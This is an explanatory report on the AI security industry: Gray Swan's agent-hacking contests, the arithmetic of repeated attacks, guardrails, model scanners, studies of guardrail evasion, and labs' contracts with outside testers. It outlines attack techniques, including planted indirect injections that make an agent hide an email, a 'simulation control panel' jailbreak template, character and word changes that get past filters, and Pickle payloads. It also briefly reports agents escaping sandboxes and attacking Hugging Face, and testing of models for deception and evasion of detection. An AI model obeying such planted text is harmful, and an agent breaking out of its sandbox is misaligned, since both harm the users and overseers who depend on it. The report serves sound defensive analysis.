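The contest that moved the Arena from chatbots to agents ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute as a sponsor. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes its design. Gray Swan built 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools, rules and a forbidden outcome, and released them in four weekly waves. In one, an agent sells insulin at a regulated price of no more than $35 a vial, and the attacker has to make it sell at least 1,250 vials at $350 or more. In another, an agent acting as a medical clerk can access 100 patients' records and must never show one patient another patient's records. Contestants could attack by chatting with the agent or, in some scenarios,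 by planting instructions in material it would read.

An AI judge first decided whether an attack had worked, and contestants who disagreed could appeal to human experts from the institute. The $171,800 prize pool rewarded speed, first breaks and the total number of breaks. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and about 62,000 of those attempts succeeded. Every model failed at least once in every scenario.

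The reported success rate of 12.7% is per user session, and a session could contain many attempts. Dividing successful attempts by total attempts gives about 3.4%. Indirect prompt injection succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct chat in 5.7%, which suggests that the agents were more likely to follow an attacker's instructions when they came from a document or web page than when the user typed them.

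*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also reports that most agents broke their rules in nearly all scenarios within 10 to 100 queries. Gray Swan measured this by replaying about 4,700 of the best successful attacks on 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest, so the result is not comparable to the 3.4%. It shows what an attacker can do with a good collection of attacks, but little about what someone starting from nothing could do. It also suggests that such a collection is worth a lot of money to a company that tests models.

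A harder contest followed at the end of 2025. This time all the attacks were indirect, and the agent also had to hide what it had done. For example, an attacker might plant text in a marketing email that makes an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model.

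The contestants had advantages that a criminal would lack. They could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and Gray Swan asked vendors to switch off their guardrails. The simulations may also have made the agents easier to fool. Attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time in coding scenarios, which Gray Swan based on transcripts of real coding agents, compared with 4.8% in scenarios with simulated tools. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection AI, lists five more rounds of the contest up to August 2026.

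### Hazard Hunt and the arithmetic of repeated attempts

Hazard Hunt, the Arena's largest challenge so far by number of attempts, ran from 16 to 27 November 2026. According to Gray Swan, 4,508 people took part and sent 5.7 million messages, each counted as an attempt. They achieved 157,308 breaks. The break rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least resistant.

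| Competition | Participants | Attempts | Breaks | Breaks per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent challenge, spring 2025 | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | 62,000 | 3.4% |
| Indirect injection, late 2025 | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | 3.2% |
| Hazard Hunt, November 2026 | 4,508 | 5.7 million | 157,308 | 2.8% |

The averages in the last column barely change, but the models, the scenarios and the definition of an attempt all changed between contests, so the averages don't show whether models have improved. A buyer can learn more from the spread between models within one contest.

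If independent attempts each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one break in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which reaches one half when k = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p). An attacker needs about 231 attempts for an even chance if the success rate is 0.3%, and 6 if it is 11.4%. For a 95% chance, the attacker needs roughly 1,000 and 25 attempts, respectively. A model with the lower rate is clearly better, but a patient person could send 231 messages in a day, and a program could send them within about an hour.

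Real attempts are not independent, and the formula can be far off, as Hazard Hunt's totals show. Participants sent an average of about 1,260 messages each. If everyone had sent that many, even to the most resistant model, the formula would give each person a 98% chance of at least one break. Only 1,179 people got one, about a quarter of those who took part. Some of the gap is presumably because many of the others sent a few messages and gave up.

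Uneven skill probably explains more. If one attacker in ten breaks a model in 3% of attempts and the other nine never do, the average rate is still 0.3% when all ten try equally often. After 231 attempts, the skilled attacker has a more than 99% chance of a break and the others have none, so an attacker picked at random has only a 10% chance. In the contest of late 2025, the 50 most active of the 464 people made about 88% of the attempts and a similar share of the breaks.

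Attackers also learn. Dziemian and colleagues saw breaks against several models speed up after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, possibly because somebody had found an effective approach and reused it. In one template, the attacker told the agent that it was inside a simulation with its own control panel. With small changes, the template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, and all 63 successful versions came from one person. Contests can encourage such reuse by basing prizes partly on the number of breaks. Reusing a template raises the rate of breaks per attempt without revealing a new weakness.

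Some goals are harder than others. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on the most resistant model in that contest and succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios. Another hundred similar attempts might add almost nothing in the other 24. Huang and colleagues found the same limit with their random codes. The success rate rose with the number of tries, then levelled off below 100%. Counting each message as an attempt also distorts the figures, because an attack that takes ten messages to set up is recorded as nine failures and one success.

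Whether an attack works depends partly on chance. When Gray Swan replayed successful attacks on the same model, many failed the second time. Dziemian and colleagues list this as a limitation of their results, because they scored each attack only once.

A company therefore cannot judge its risk from the break rate. A newcomer may need far more than 231 attempts to break the most robust model, but someone who already has the right template may need two.

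### A smaller pool of attackers

On 20 October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with a competition in which four AI developers sponsored $300,000 in prizes for indirect attacks on agents. Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people were now both able and willing to attack frontier models. Labs had made their models much more robust, and fooling an agent takes more technical knowledge than fooling a chatbot. The attacker may have to set up a website or write a forum post that the agent will come across during a task, and understand which tools the agent can use.

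Fredrikson has an interest in saying so, because a company that can supply attackers is more valuable when they are scarce. The head counts do not obviously support his claim. The Arena's Discord channel still has about 15,000 members, and Hazard Hunt, held after the interview, drew more than twice as many people as the agent contest of spring 2025. Fredrikson attributes the steady membership to Gray Swan's hard work to keep people interested, and says the community would otherwise be shrinking. The indirect contest's low turnout of 464 fits his claim better, though its prize pool was only $40,000.

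The useful number is how many members find attacks, not how many have joined. If some 50 people produce most of the successful attacks in a contest on AI agents, the skill outside the labs depends on a group that a single lab could afford to hire. Losing ten of them would reduce that skill far more than losing 5,000 members who never find an attack.

Fredrikson thinks that an undergraduate without a technical background could still become fairly competent without years of experience. The relaunched Arena offers training certificates and has beginners' challenges that stay open between competitions. The best performers can get invitations to work on tests for Gray Swan's customers, which gives people like the Melbourne lawyer a way into the field without a doctorate or a job at a lab.

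The Arena is also an entry point that Gray Swan controls. In 2024 a talented amateur could practise on any public chatbot, but practising on agents requires a simulated company with working email, files and payments, which the Arena provides for free. Gray Swan picks the models and the forbidden outcomes, so contestants get better at breaking targets they don't choose. People outside the labs can keep developing the skill this way as long as the company keeps the site open and sponsors keep funding the prizes.

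Gray Swan released the software for its late-2025 contest, which makes the company slightly less necessary because anyone can now run the scenarios against a model of their choice. It withheld almost all of the attacks, publishing only 95, none of which worked on a closed model. Newcomers can use the software to practice, but they have to rediscover most of what the best contestants already know.

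## How the firms turn attacks into defences, and how well those hold

A list of successful attacks shows where a company's AI system is weak but doesn't fix it. Most enterprise customers would rather buy protection, so the firms use their attack records to build it, usually as a guardrail. HiddenLayer and Protect AI also sell model scanners, which deal with a different danger.

### From attack records to a guardrail

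The guardrails these firms sell are mostly classifiers, which score text by how much it resembles an attack. The guardrail blocks any text that scores above a set threshold. To train the classifier, a vendor needs many attacks and harmless requests, each correctly labelled.

Labelling attacks is usually slow, but Lakera's game Gandalf does it automatically by checking whether the player got the password, as *Gandalf the Red* (2025) explains. According to *Lakera Guard*, a documentation page from Mozilla.ai, more than a million players have written over 80 million prompts. Lakera has released 279,000 of them, about 0.3%. It uses the rest, which rivals cannot copy, to help train its guardrail, Lakera Guard.

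Gray Swan does the same with its Arena contests. Link describes more than a million attack records, which the company uses to train Cygnal, its guardrail, and Shade, its automated attacker. These records are more useful than Gandalf's for protecting agents, because many show an agent misusing a tool rather than a chatbot revealing a password.

The guardrail then has to go where the attacks arrive. Gray Swan's *Runtime Defense That Evolves as Fast as the Threats* places Cygnal between the user and the model, between the agent and its tools, and between the agent and the documents it retrieves. The last position matters most for indirect prompt injection, because the user's request is harmless. Customers set the thresholds and choose whether Cygnal blocks, flags or rewrites what it catches. Lakera Guard can work through a gateway, a program that passes a company's requests to its models. In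 the setup that Apache APISIX's *ai-lakera-guard* describes, the gateway sends each prompt to Lakera, which returns a single verdict based on thresholds in the customer's policy.

Attackers soon find new ways past a guardrail, so the vendor retrains it. In *Stay Ahead of AI Threats*, Gray Swan promises to update Cygnal as contestants discover new techniques, and Lakera reports that Guard learns from more than 100,000 new adversarial samples a day. A firm that sells a guardrail therefore has a commercial reason to keep paying attackers long after any one customer's test ends.

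### Model scanners

A model scanner checks a model before anyone loads it, whereas a guardrail works while the AI system is running. Developers download many free models from sites such as Hugging Face, and some of the files use a format called Pickle. A Pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the model in memory, which the computer carries out as it loads the file. An attacker can add an instruction that runs another program, such as one that copies the company's passwords, and the model may still work normally.

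Safer formats than Pickle exist, but Qin, Li and colleagues (*DITTO*, 2026) still found Pickle files in 929 of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026.

Protect AI's free scanner, ModelScan, looks for calls to functions listed as dangerous. Its commercial scanner, Guardian, checks files on Hugging Face. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by April 2025 Guardian had scanned 4.47 million model versions and flagged 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Guardian also draws on reports from outside bounty hunters, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*.

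HiddenLayer's scanner checks open models before they enter a catalogue that Microsoft curates for its cloud customers. In a post for Microsoft, HiddenLayer's Hiep Dang and a co-author list checks for malicious code, software vulnerabilities, backdoors and signs of tampering. A backdoor can be much harder to find than malicious code because it may exist only in the model's parameters. The file then contains no suspicious instructions, and the model behaves normally until a certain phrase appears. In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* was still describing research that laid the groundwork for a practical scanner for such backdoors.

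Outside tests of the scanners gave mixed results. In *PickleBall* (2025), ModelScan raised no false alarms but passed nine malicious models as safe, five of which called dangerous functions missing from its list. Qin and colleagues found that ModelScan could process only 69.8% of their files and wrongly flagged 4.2% of the harmless ones it did process. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, processed nearly all the files but wrongly flagged 25.4% of the harmless ones. The researchers counted as harmless all 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe". Their own scanner missed no attacks and had a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, but they had also built the benchmark.

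In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), Guardian flagged several of the researchers' malicious test files and PickleScan flagged none. Relying on one scanner is a real risk, even though a scanner has an easier job than a guardrail. Whether a file runs a hidden program is a matter of fact, while people can disagree about whether a sentence is an attack.

### A million requests and 100 attacks

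Suppose a company's assistant receives a million requests, and 100 of them are attacks. Its guardrail catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of normal requests. It would then catch 95 attacks and raise about 5,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 54 would be real.

In general, if π is the share of requests that are attacks, d the share of attacks the guardrail catches and f the share of normal requests it wrongly flags, the chance that an alarm is real is:

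πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Because so few requests are attacks, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. Detecting every attack would add five catches and leave the alarms about as unreliable as before. For half of the alarms to be real, the guardrail could wrongly flag only about one normal request in 10,000.

If an employee spends five minutes on each false alarm, the reviews take more than 400 hours a month. If the guardrail blocks requests automatically, it turns away 5,000 harmless ones. Either way, the company will want to raise the threshold. Suppose a higher threshold catches 70 attacks and produces 500 false alarms. Going back to the lower threshold would catch 25 more attacks but produce 4,500 more false alarms, or 180 for each extra attack. That is worthwhile only if a missed attack does more than 180 times as much harm as a false alarm.

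A bank whose agent can move money may well accept more false alarms in order to catch more attacks, while a shop whose chatbot recommends shoes probably won't. Both could buy the same guardrail and get quite different protection because they set different thresholds. An advertised detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

In *Gate AI*, a paper on their own detector, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) chose a threshold that keeps false alarms at or below 1%. They write that above roughly that level, users start to ignore the detector or work around it. In the example, 1% would mean 10,000 false alarms a month, already too many for a person to read.

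The example also assumes that attackers send their 100 attacks and then stop. An attacker who notices a block can reword the attack and try again.

### Guardrails against attackers who adapt

*Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, April 2025) tested whether disguised prompts could get past six guardrails. The researchers, who included Garraghan, came from Lancaster University and Mindgard. They altered 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks, either by changing the characters or by changing some of the words, and counted how often each guardrail labelled an altered prompt as harmless.

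The table gives the results for prompt injections, averaged over all the techniques of each type. The sixth guardrail, from Nvidia, detects only jailbreaks.

| Guardrail | Evasion by changing characters | Evasion by changing words |
|---|---|---|
| Vijil | 88% | 15% |
| Protect AI, version 1 | 77% | 95% |
| Microsoft Azure Prompt Shield | 72% | 63% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 70% | 3% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 20% | 68% |

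The second version of Protect AI's detector was much better than the first against attacks that changed characters, but attacks that changed words still got past it about two times in three. Meta's guardrail was weaker against changed characters than changed words. An attacker can also choose the most effective technique, which got every prompt past the guardrails. Hackett and colleagues also used Protect AI's open detector to work out which words to change in attacks on Microsoft's closed one, which modestly raised the success rate for most of the techniques they tried.

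These figures measure whether attacks got past the guardrail, not whether the model obeyed them. Mindgard also sells security testing, so it benefits when buyers hear that guardrails fail. The researchers gave the vendors plenty of time, first contacting them in February 2024, and all the vendors agreed to publication.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues designed attacks against each of 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. They used several kinds of automated search and ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. The automated success rates are the share of test cases in which the search eventually succeeded, not the share of individual attempts that did.

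Four of the 12 defences were filters that detect attacks. The search beat Protect AI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor in more than 90% of cases, and an academic filter called PIGuard in 71%. Two other defences, which reword or rearrange the model's instructions, had let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but the adaptive search beat them more than 95% of the time. It succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, a method of training models to resist jailbreaks. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* lists that method among work by the company's researchers.

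The human contestants were better attackers than the search software. On a subset of cases where Nasr and colleagues could compare the two, the software succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants collectively broke every case.

Many of the attacks that got past the filters looked like ordinary office text. One was written as a company policy requiring the agent to delete a file whenever it rescheduled a meeting. A filter strict enough to block that message would also block many real company policies, so the customer still has to choose between missed attacks and false alarms.

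### What a defender can reply

One of the vendors' three main replies is that the tests used old products. Gray Swan argues that most guardrails are trained on public collections of attacks that stopped working months ago, while Cygnal is trained on current ones. Protect AI's improvement between versions shows that retraining can help a good deal. But attackers can adapt to the newest version too, and Nasr and colleagues found that defences trained on a fixed set of attacks failed against new ones.

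Another reply is that no customer should rely on a single filter. *Gandalf the Red* recommends combining several defences, limiting what the application does, and using defences that adapt to the attacker. If three filters each miss 10% of attacks, and their misses are unrelated, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. But false alarms also add up, so three filters that each flag 0.5% of normal requests would together flag about 1.5%, or 15,000 in the example of a million requests.

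Different filters also tend to miss the same attacks, because many learn from similar examples and an attacker can search for a message that gets past all of them. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several guardrails combined. Limiting what the application can do looks more promising, because an agent without the ability to send money can't be tricked into sending it to a thief.

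A vendor can also argue that a guardrail only has to make attacks take a lot of effort. The 2025 results don't rule this out. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could fail, but did not measure how much effort a real criminal would need. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and their search could see the filters' scores. A criminal who sees only refusals, and loses the account after a dozen of them, has a harder task. However, the human contestants succeeded with limited information. Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful for stopping unskilled attackers, who are probably most of the attackers a typical company faces.

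### Vendors' figures and outside figures

Readers can compare Lakera's own numbers for Lakera Guard with an outside test. Lakera advertises a false positive rate of 0.16% and a score of 97.7% on PINT, its own prompt-injection benchmark. In June 2026, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia tested 33 systems from 17 developers in *BELLS-O*, including Lakera Guard at its default settings. None of the three works for a guardrail vendor, and the UK AI Security Institute gave them a grant.

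| Test of Lakera Guard in *BELLS-O* | Attacks or harmful requests caught | Harmless requests wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 89.6% | 20.3% |
| Jailbreaks | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| Prompt injection | 95.6% | 14.4% |

Lakera could fairly object to the jailbreak figure. Waibl and colleagues disguised harmless questions as jailbreaks and counted it as a mistake when a guardrail flagged them, but many customers would want to block anyone who writes to their chatbot in code, even when the question is harmless.

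The harmless requests in the first row were 300 everyday questions with no disguise, so that result is harder to explain away. At a false-alarm rate of 0.16%, Lakera Guard should have flagged at most one of them, but it flagged about 61. Qwen3Guard, a free model from the Chinese company Alibaba, caught 94.9% of the harmful requests in the same test and flagged none of the harmless ones.

The default settings may account for much of the gap. Lakera tells customers to tune the product with lists of permitted content and separate policies for each project, and the advertised rate may describe traffic after that work. A buyer who keeps the default settings could get a rate much closer to the outside result. In the example of a million requests, Lakera's rate would produce 1,600 false alarms, while the *BELLS-O* rate for prompt injection would produce about 144,000.

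Lakera Guard caught more prompt injections than any other system in the *BELLS-O* test. PIGuard came second with 92.1%, and it wrongly flagged only 0.3% of harmless requests, but Nasr and colleagues beat it in 71% of cases. *BELLS-O* deliberately left out attacks that a program has optimised against a particular target, so its figures show how well a guardrail handles familiar attacks, and a buyer worried about determined attackers needs a test that includes optimised ones.

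Vendors often run comparisons, which tend to favour their own products. Waibl and colleagues point to Guardrails AI's index of 24 guardrails, in which the company's own products lead most of the categories. JFrog, which competes with Protect AI, advertises that its scanner eliminates 96% of the false positives that other scanners produce on Hugging Face. Unit 42, the research group at Palo Alto Networks, which also sells AI security, tested the guardrails of AI platforms and found that they often mistook requests to review code for attacks.

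Even a neutral test can favour one product by accident. In the first run of *BELLS-O*, a small model from the French company Mistral won easily with about 97%. The researchers were suspicious because another Mistral model had written some of the test questions, so they had a different model reword them. The small model's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much.

### Selling both the test and the remedy

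Gray Swan sells Shade to find a customer's weaknesses and Cygnal to protect against them. A company that sells both earns more if the test finds serious problems, and still more if a second test shows that its guardrail has solved them. This can affect the results without anyone lying, because testers choose the attack goals and decide what counts as a break, and their decisions can each be reasonable but all favour the company.

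A company that buys a guardrail mainly because its competitors have one may be content with a simple before-and-after comparison. In an invented example, Shade achieves 60 of 200 attack goals against a company's agent before the company installs Cygnal, and six afterwards. The agent is safer against those attacks, but Shade and Cygnal both learned from Arena records, so the second run partly tests the guardrail on attacks it has already seen. Another team with its own methods might still achieve 40 of the goals.

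Gray Swan could reduce the problem by keeping some attacks out of Cygnal's training and using only those for the second run. The customer could also hire a different firm for the second run, but that costs more, and many buyers want to get all their AI security from one supplier.

Firms have good reasons to sell both testing and protection. A firm that protects live systems sees attacks that a tester would never think of, and a customer whose guardrail fails badly may not renew the contract. Income from protection also pays for attack research that no single test's fee would cover. SecurityWeek reports that HiddenLayer will use its new $100 million to expand its protection of AI systems while they run, especially coding agents.

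Finding attacks and selling defences against them gives a firm a reason to keep the attacks secret. Gray Swan advertises that most of the attacks its community has found are unpublished. Secrecy makes its defence, Cygnal, more valuable, because rivals cannot train on attacks they haven't seen, and it also keeps the attacks from criminals. But it prevents outside researchers from using the attacks to test Cygnal or other defences.

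Gray Swan claims that Cygnal has the highest block rate and the lowest false positive rate on the market. Neither *BELLS-O* nor the two 2025 studies of guardrails tested Cygnal.

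## What frontier labs pay for and on what terms

A frontier lab can retrain its own model, so it needs another company's guardrail less than a bank does. It hires outside firms mainly to attack a model before release or to measure what harm the model could do if misused. Only some of the terms are public, and many of those come from OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which includes excerpts from the company's agreements with outside testers.

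### One engagement, from scope to system card

OpenAI also described most stages of such work in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. The nonprofit asked developers to say who had tested their models before release and on what conditions. OpenAI answered about o3, which it had given to government institutes in the United States and Britain and to three other groups, including Pattern Labs, a startup now called Irregular.

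METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, measured how much o3 could do on its own, and Apollo Research looked for deception. Pattern Labs tested whether o3 could evade detection, attack a simulated network and exploit software flaws. Most of Gray Swan's work instead tests how easily others can attack a model. OpenAI describes tests like Pattern Labs' and the others' on o3 as open-ended because the outside team applies its own methods, though to a particular capability.

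The testers received early versions of o3 and the final launch candidates. OpenAI listed three kinds of access but did not say which testers got which: the ordinary interface with its filters on, the same interface with the filters off, and a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request because it has not learned to refuse. Testing with the filters off shows whether the model itself refuses harmful requests, and testing the helpful-only version shows what an attacker could get after defeating every safeguard.

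No tester had continuous access for more than three weeks. OpenAI capped testers' queries, but at a higher limit than for paying customers. It would also keep no record of their prompts if they asked and it was technically feasible. A security firm has a commercial reason to ask, since a lab that keeps the firm's prompts can train its next model to resist them.

Pattern Labs then reported to OpenAI. Pre-release results fell under a nondisclosure agreement or needed OpenAI's approval to be published. OpenAI put excerpts or summaries in the system card and showed testers the summaries first, but it kept "the final say" over the card's content.

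Other developers disclosed less in the same survey. xAI reported that it had commissioned no such tests of its model. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, planned to share its model with outside organisations but would not name them.

The survey answers cover access and publication but not repairs, so it is unclear what OpenAI changed because of Pattern Labs' work. OpenAI did publish its response to outside reviewers for gpt-oss, a model anyone can download. The reviewers recommended changes to an experiment in which OpenAI retrained the model to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it, and OpenAI recorded which changes it adopted and why it rejected the rest. The reviewers checked OpenAI's method but did not attack the model themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, which include time to fix findings before publication, according to *OpenAI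 sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

### What a supplier may publish

Under the contract excerpts, a supplier may reuse its work for noncommercial research and teaching if it reveals none of OpenAI's confidential information and OpenAI approves the publication in writing beforehand, which in effect gives OpenAI a veto. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model version that is not publicly available on the planned publication date, and anything the supplier discovered by using that version.

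Suppose a firm finds 20 attacks on an April version of a model, and OpenAI fixes 14 of them before releasing a different version in June. Because the April version is never released, everything the firm discovered with it stays confidential. On a literal reading of the agreement, that includes the six attacks that still work on the June version. An outsider who found the same six with an ordinary subscription would not have signed the agreement.

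The firm could also test the June version independently, and OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that testers may publish such results without its approval. But because the firm would already know where to look, a cautious lawyer would probably tell it to ask OpenAI first. Either way, readers would learn nothing about the 14 attacks that OpenAI fixed, so they couldn't tell how much the testing had improved the model. Another excerpt lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but few people may still be using the model by then.

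The commercial restriction could matter more to a startup than to a university. Under one excerpt, the supplier's work product is confidential and may be used only to serve OpenAI. A firm that signed this could not train a guardrail on the attacks it had found. Gray Swan uses the records from its Arena for such training, but it may have negotiated different terms, since OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative and treats red teaming as separate from these assessments.

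OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, though some decline. It says payment never depends on the result, but it gives no amounts. A supplier bound by the excerpted agreement could not reveal its price either, because the agreement's terms are confidential. Even when payment does not depend on the result, the supplier still hopes for the next contract, and how much that matters depends on how much of its income comes from labs. Link counts Gray Swan's customers but does not divide its revenue between labs and other companies, so outsiders cannot tell whether Gray Swan could afford to lose a lab as a customer.

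### Gray Swan in the system cards

By May 2026, according to Link, 11 recent system cards had cited Gray Swan, including cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. These citations help the company sell to customers other than frontier labs. Jake Flomenberg, a partner at Gray Swan investor Wing, said in the same announcement that few security vendors have frontier labs as customers, and that companies now want the same standard for their own AI. A startup might therefore accept a modest fee and strict secrecy in exchange for being cited in a system card.

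In the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for example, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on "an external benchmark for prompt injection by Gray Swan". In the same paragraph, it described the model's overall resistance to attack as broadly comparable to that of two earlier models, with scores between theirs on tests of coding and computer use.

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, is less flattering. It concludes that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injections, and it criticizes Anthropic for reporting this and other setbacks "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". Both accounts can be true, since a model can lead on one benchmark and get worse on another. Gray Swan's benchmark may be fair, but Anthropic decided which result to put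 in the summary.

*Gray Swan*, an unofficial summary of the card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, gives more detail about two kinds of test. In one, the company Gray Swan used 19 scenarios from a benchmark it maintains with the UK AI Security Institute, and Mythos Preview had the lowest attack success rate of the models compared. In the other, Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, had up to 200 attempts to make the model misbehave while coding, so the results can't be compared with a per-attempt success rate.

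Gray Swan and Anthropic also found and corrected mistakes in how the benchmark graded attacks, and the published figures use the corrected grades. A tester should fix such mistakes, and the tested company may be well placed to notice them, but this meant Anthropic helped decide what counted as a successful attack on its own model. To judge the corrections, a reader would need the figures from before and after, with examples of attacks whose grades changed.

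Later cards follow a similar pattern. In one, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an "external" benchmark for indirect prompt injection. The summary sentence making this claim does not name the benchmark's maker. Another Anthropic card has a separate section of about two pages on external red teaming, followed by sections on adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty programme.

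The summary sentences about Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 give a ranking but leave out most of what a buyer would want to know, including any rate, who chose the scenarios, how long the testers had and what they were paid. A buyer also can't assume that a card includes everything a tester found, because under OpenAI's terms, at least, the lab can leave out a finding and the tester cannot publish it on its own.

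### Private arenas and sponsored prizes

Gray Swan also runs private versions of its Arena for frontier labs. According to Kahn, the public site offers only models with guardrails, while the private arenas sometimes use models without them. Gray Swan vets the participants, who sign nondisclosure agreements, so labs can have many skilled people test a model that they would never open to the public.

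Contestants in a private arena can practise, perhaps on better targets than they could reach alone, but secrecy prevents them from teaching others what they find. A few private engagements could occupy much of the small group who find most of the attacks, and everyone else would then miss out on what that group learns.

Labs also pay for some public contests. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 contest that relaunched the Arena. Gray Swan released new scenarios every week until 2 November. The prize pool was more than seven times that of the late-2025 contest on indirect prompt injection. If the four sponsors split it equally, each paid $75,000, probably less than a frontier lab pays one security engineer for a year. The prizes go to the contestants, so the total excludes whatever the labs pay Gray Swan for its own work.

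Some of that work is building simulated environments where an agent can misbehave safely. Fredrikson told Kahn that Gray Swan attacks its own environments, and has others attack them, to check whether an agent could escape. During a contest, it watches for signs that an agent has found an unknown software flaw and broken out. A human contestant must direct each agent, and Gray Swan bans anyone who ignores an agent that is misbehaving. Labs have reason for concern, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026.

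### Haize Labs and Irregular

Dina reports that Haize Labs also worked with frontier labs on red teaming and safeguards, and sold an evaluation and monitoring platform to large enterprises. It helped small businesses for free. The lab work gave the young firm valuable experience and credibility, but Dina does not give the terms of the lab contracts, so it is hard to tell how much income they brought in.

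Irregular's work is better documented. According to SiliconANGLE's *Irregular raises $80M to set AI security standards for frontier models* (2025), the company raised $80 million in September 2025. Gray Swan's 2026 round was half that size. By then, OpenAI had cited Irregular's evaluations in the system cards for GPT-4, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5. Anthropic had used Irregular's SOLVE framework to vet the hacking risks of Claude 4, and the UK government had also used the framework. Irregular also sells defensive tools, and it wrote a paper with Anthropic on protecting model files and users' data.

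OpenAI lists Irregular's assessment of GPT-5 among the reports that testers published after OpenAI reviewed them for confidentiality and accuracy. So a startup can publish under these terms, but readers see only the version OpenAI approved, which makes it harder to know what the review removed.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that outside evaluators would work inside their companies. Most of these evaluators test for dangerous model behaviour rather than the security holes Gray Swan looks for, but their published terms still show what a tester can negotiate.

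Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The team's six members have company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in predefined sensitive categories. Anthropic decides what belongs in those categories.

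METR had accepted stricter terms before. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, covering February and March 2026, METR wrote a private report for each participating lab and could then disclose only the non-public information that the labs approved. On 20 October METR published another review that it had begun under old terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and its feedback led only to minor changes.

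Anthropic's control still mattered after it lost the veto. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on the missing evidence, so readers know which parts they have to take on trust.

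OpenAI announced its embedded assessment programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and can request redactions and publication delays. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months and considers the right to explain the limits of its work essential. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an unpaid six-week project for which OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff.

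The table compares these terms with the older ones.

| Tester | Can the lab stop publication? | What can the lab ask to remove? | What can the tester tell readers about the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's suppliers, under the 2025 excerpts | Yes, by withholding written approval | Confidential information, including results from unreleased versions | Only what OpenAI allows |
| METR, reviewing Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | Yes | Any part of the review | METR disclosed the terms and that Anthropic made no redactions |
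| METR, working inside Anthropic | No | Sensitive information, as Anthropic defines it | Whether Anthropic redacted anything important to the findings |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | No veto announced | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Only results on models that OpenAI keeps internal | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether redactions mattered |

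Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. The restriction protects OpenAI against careless remarks and rumours, but an employee's account may be the only evidence of a problem.

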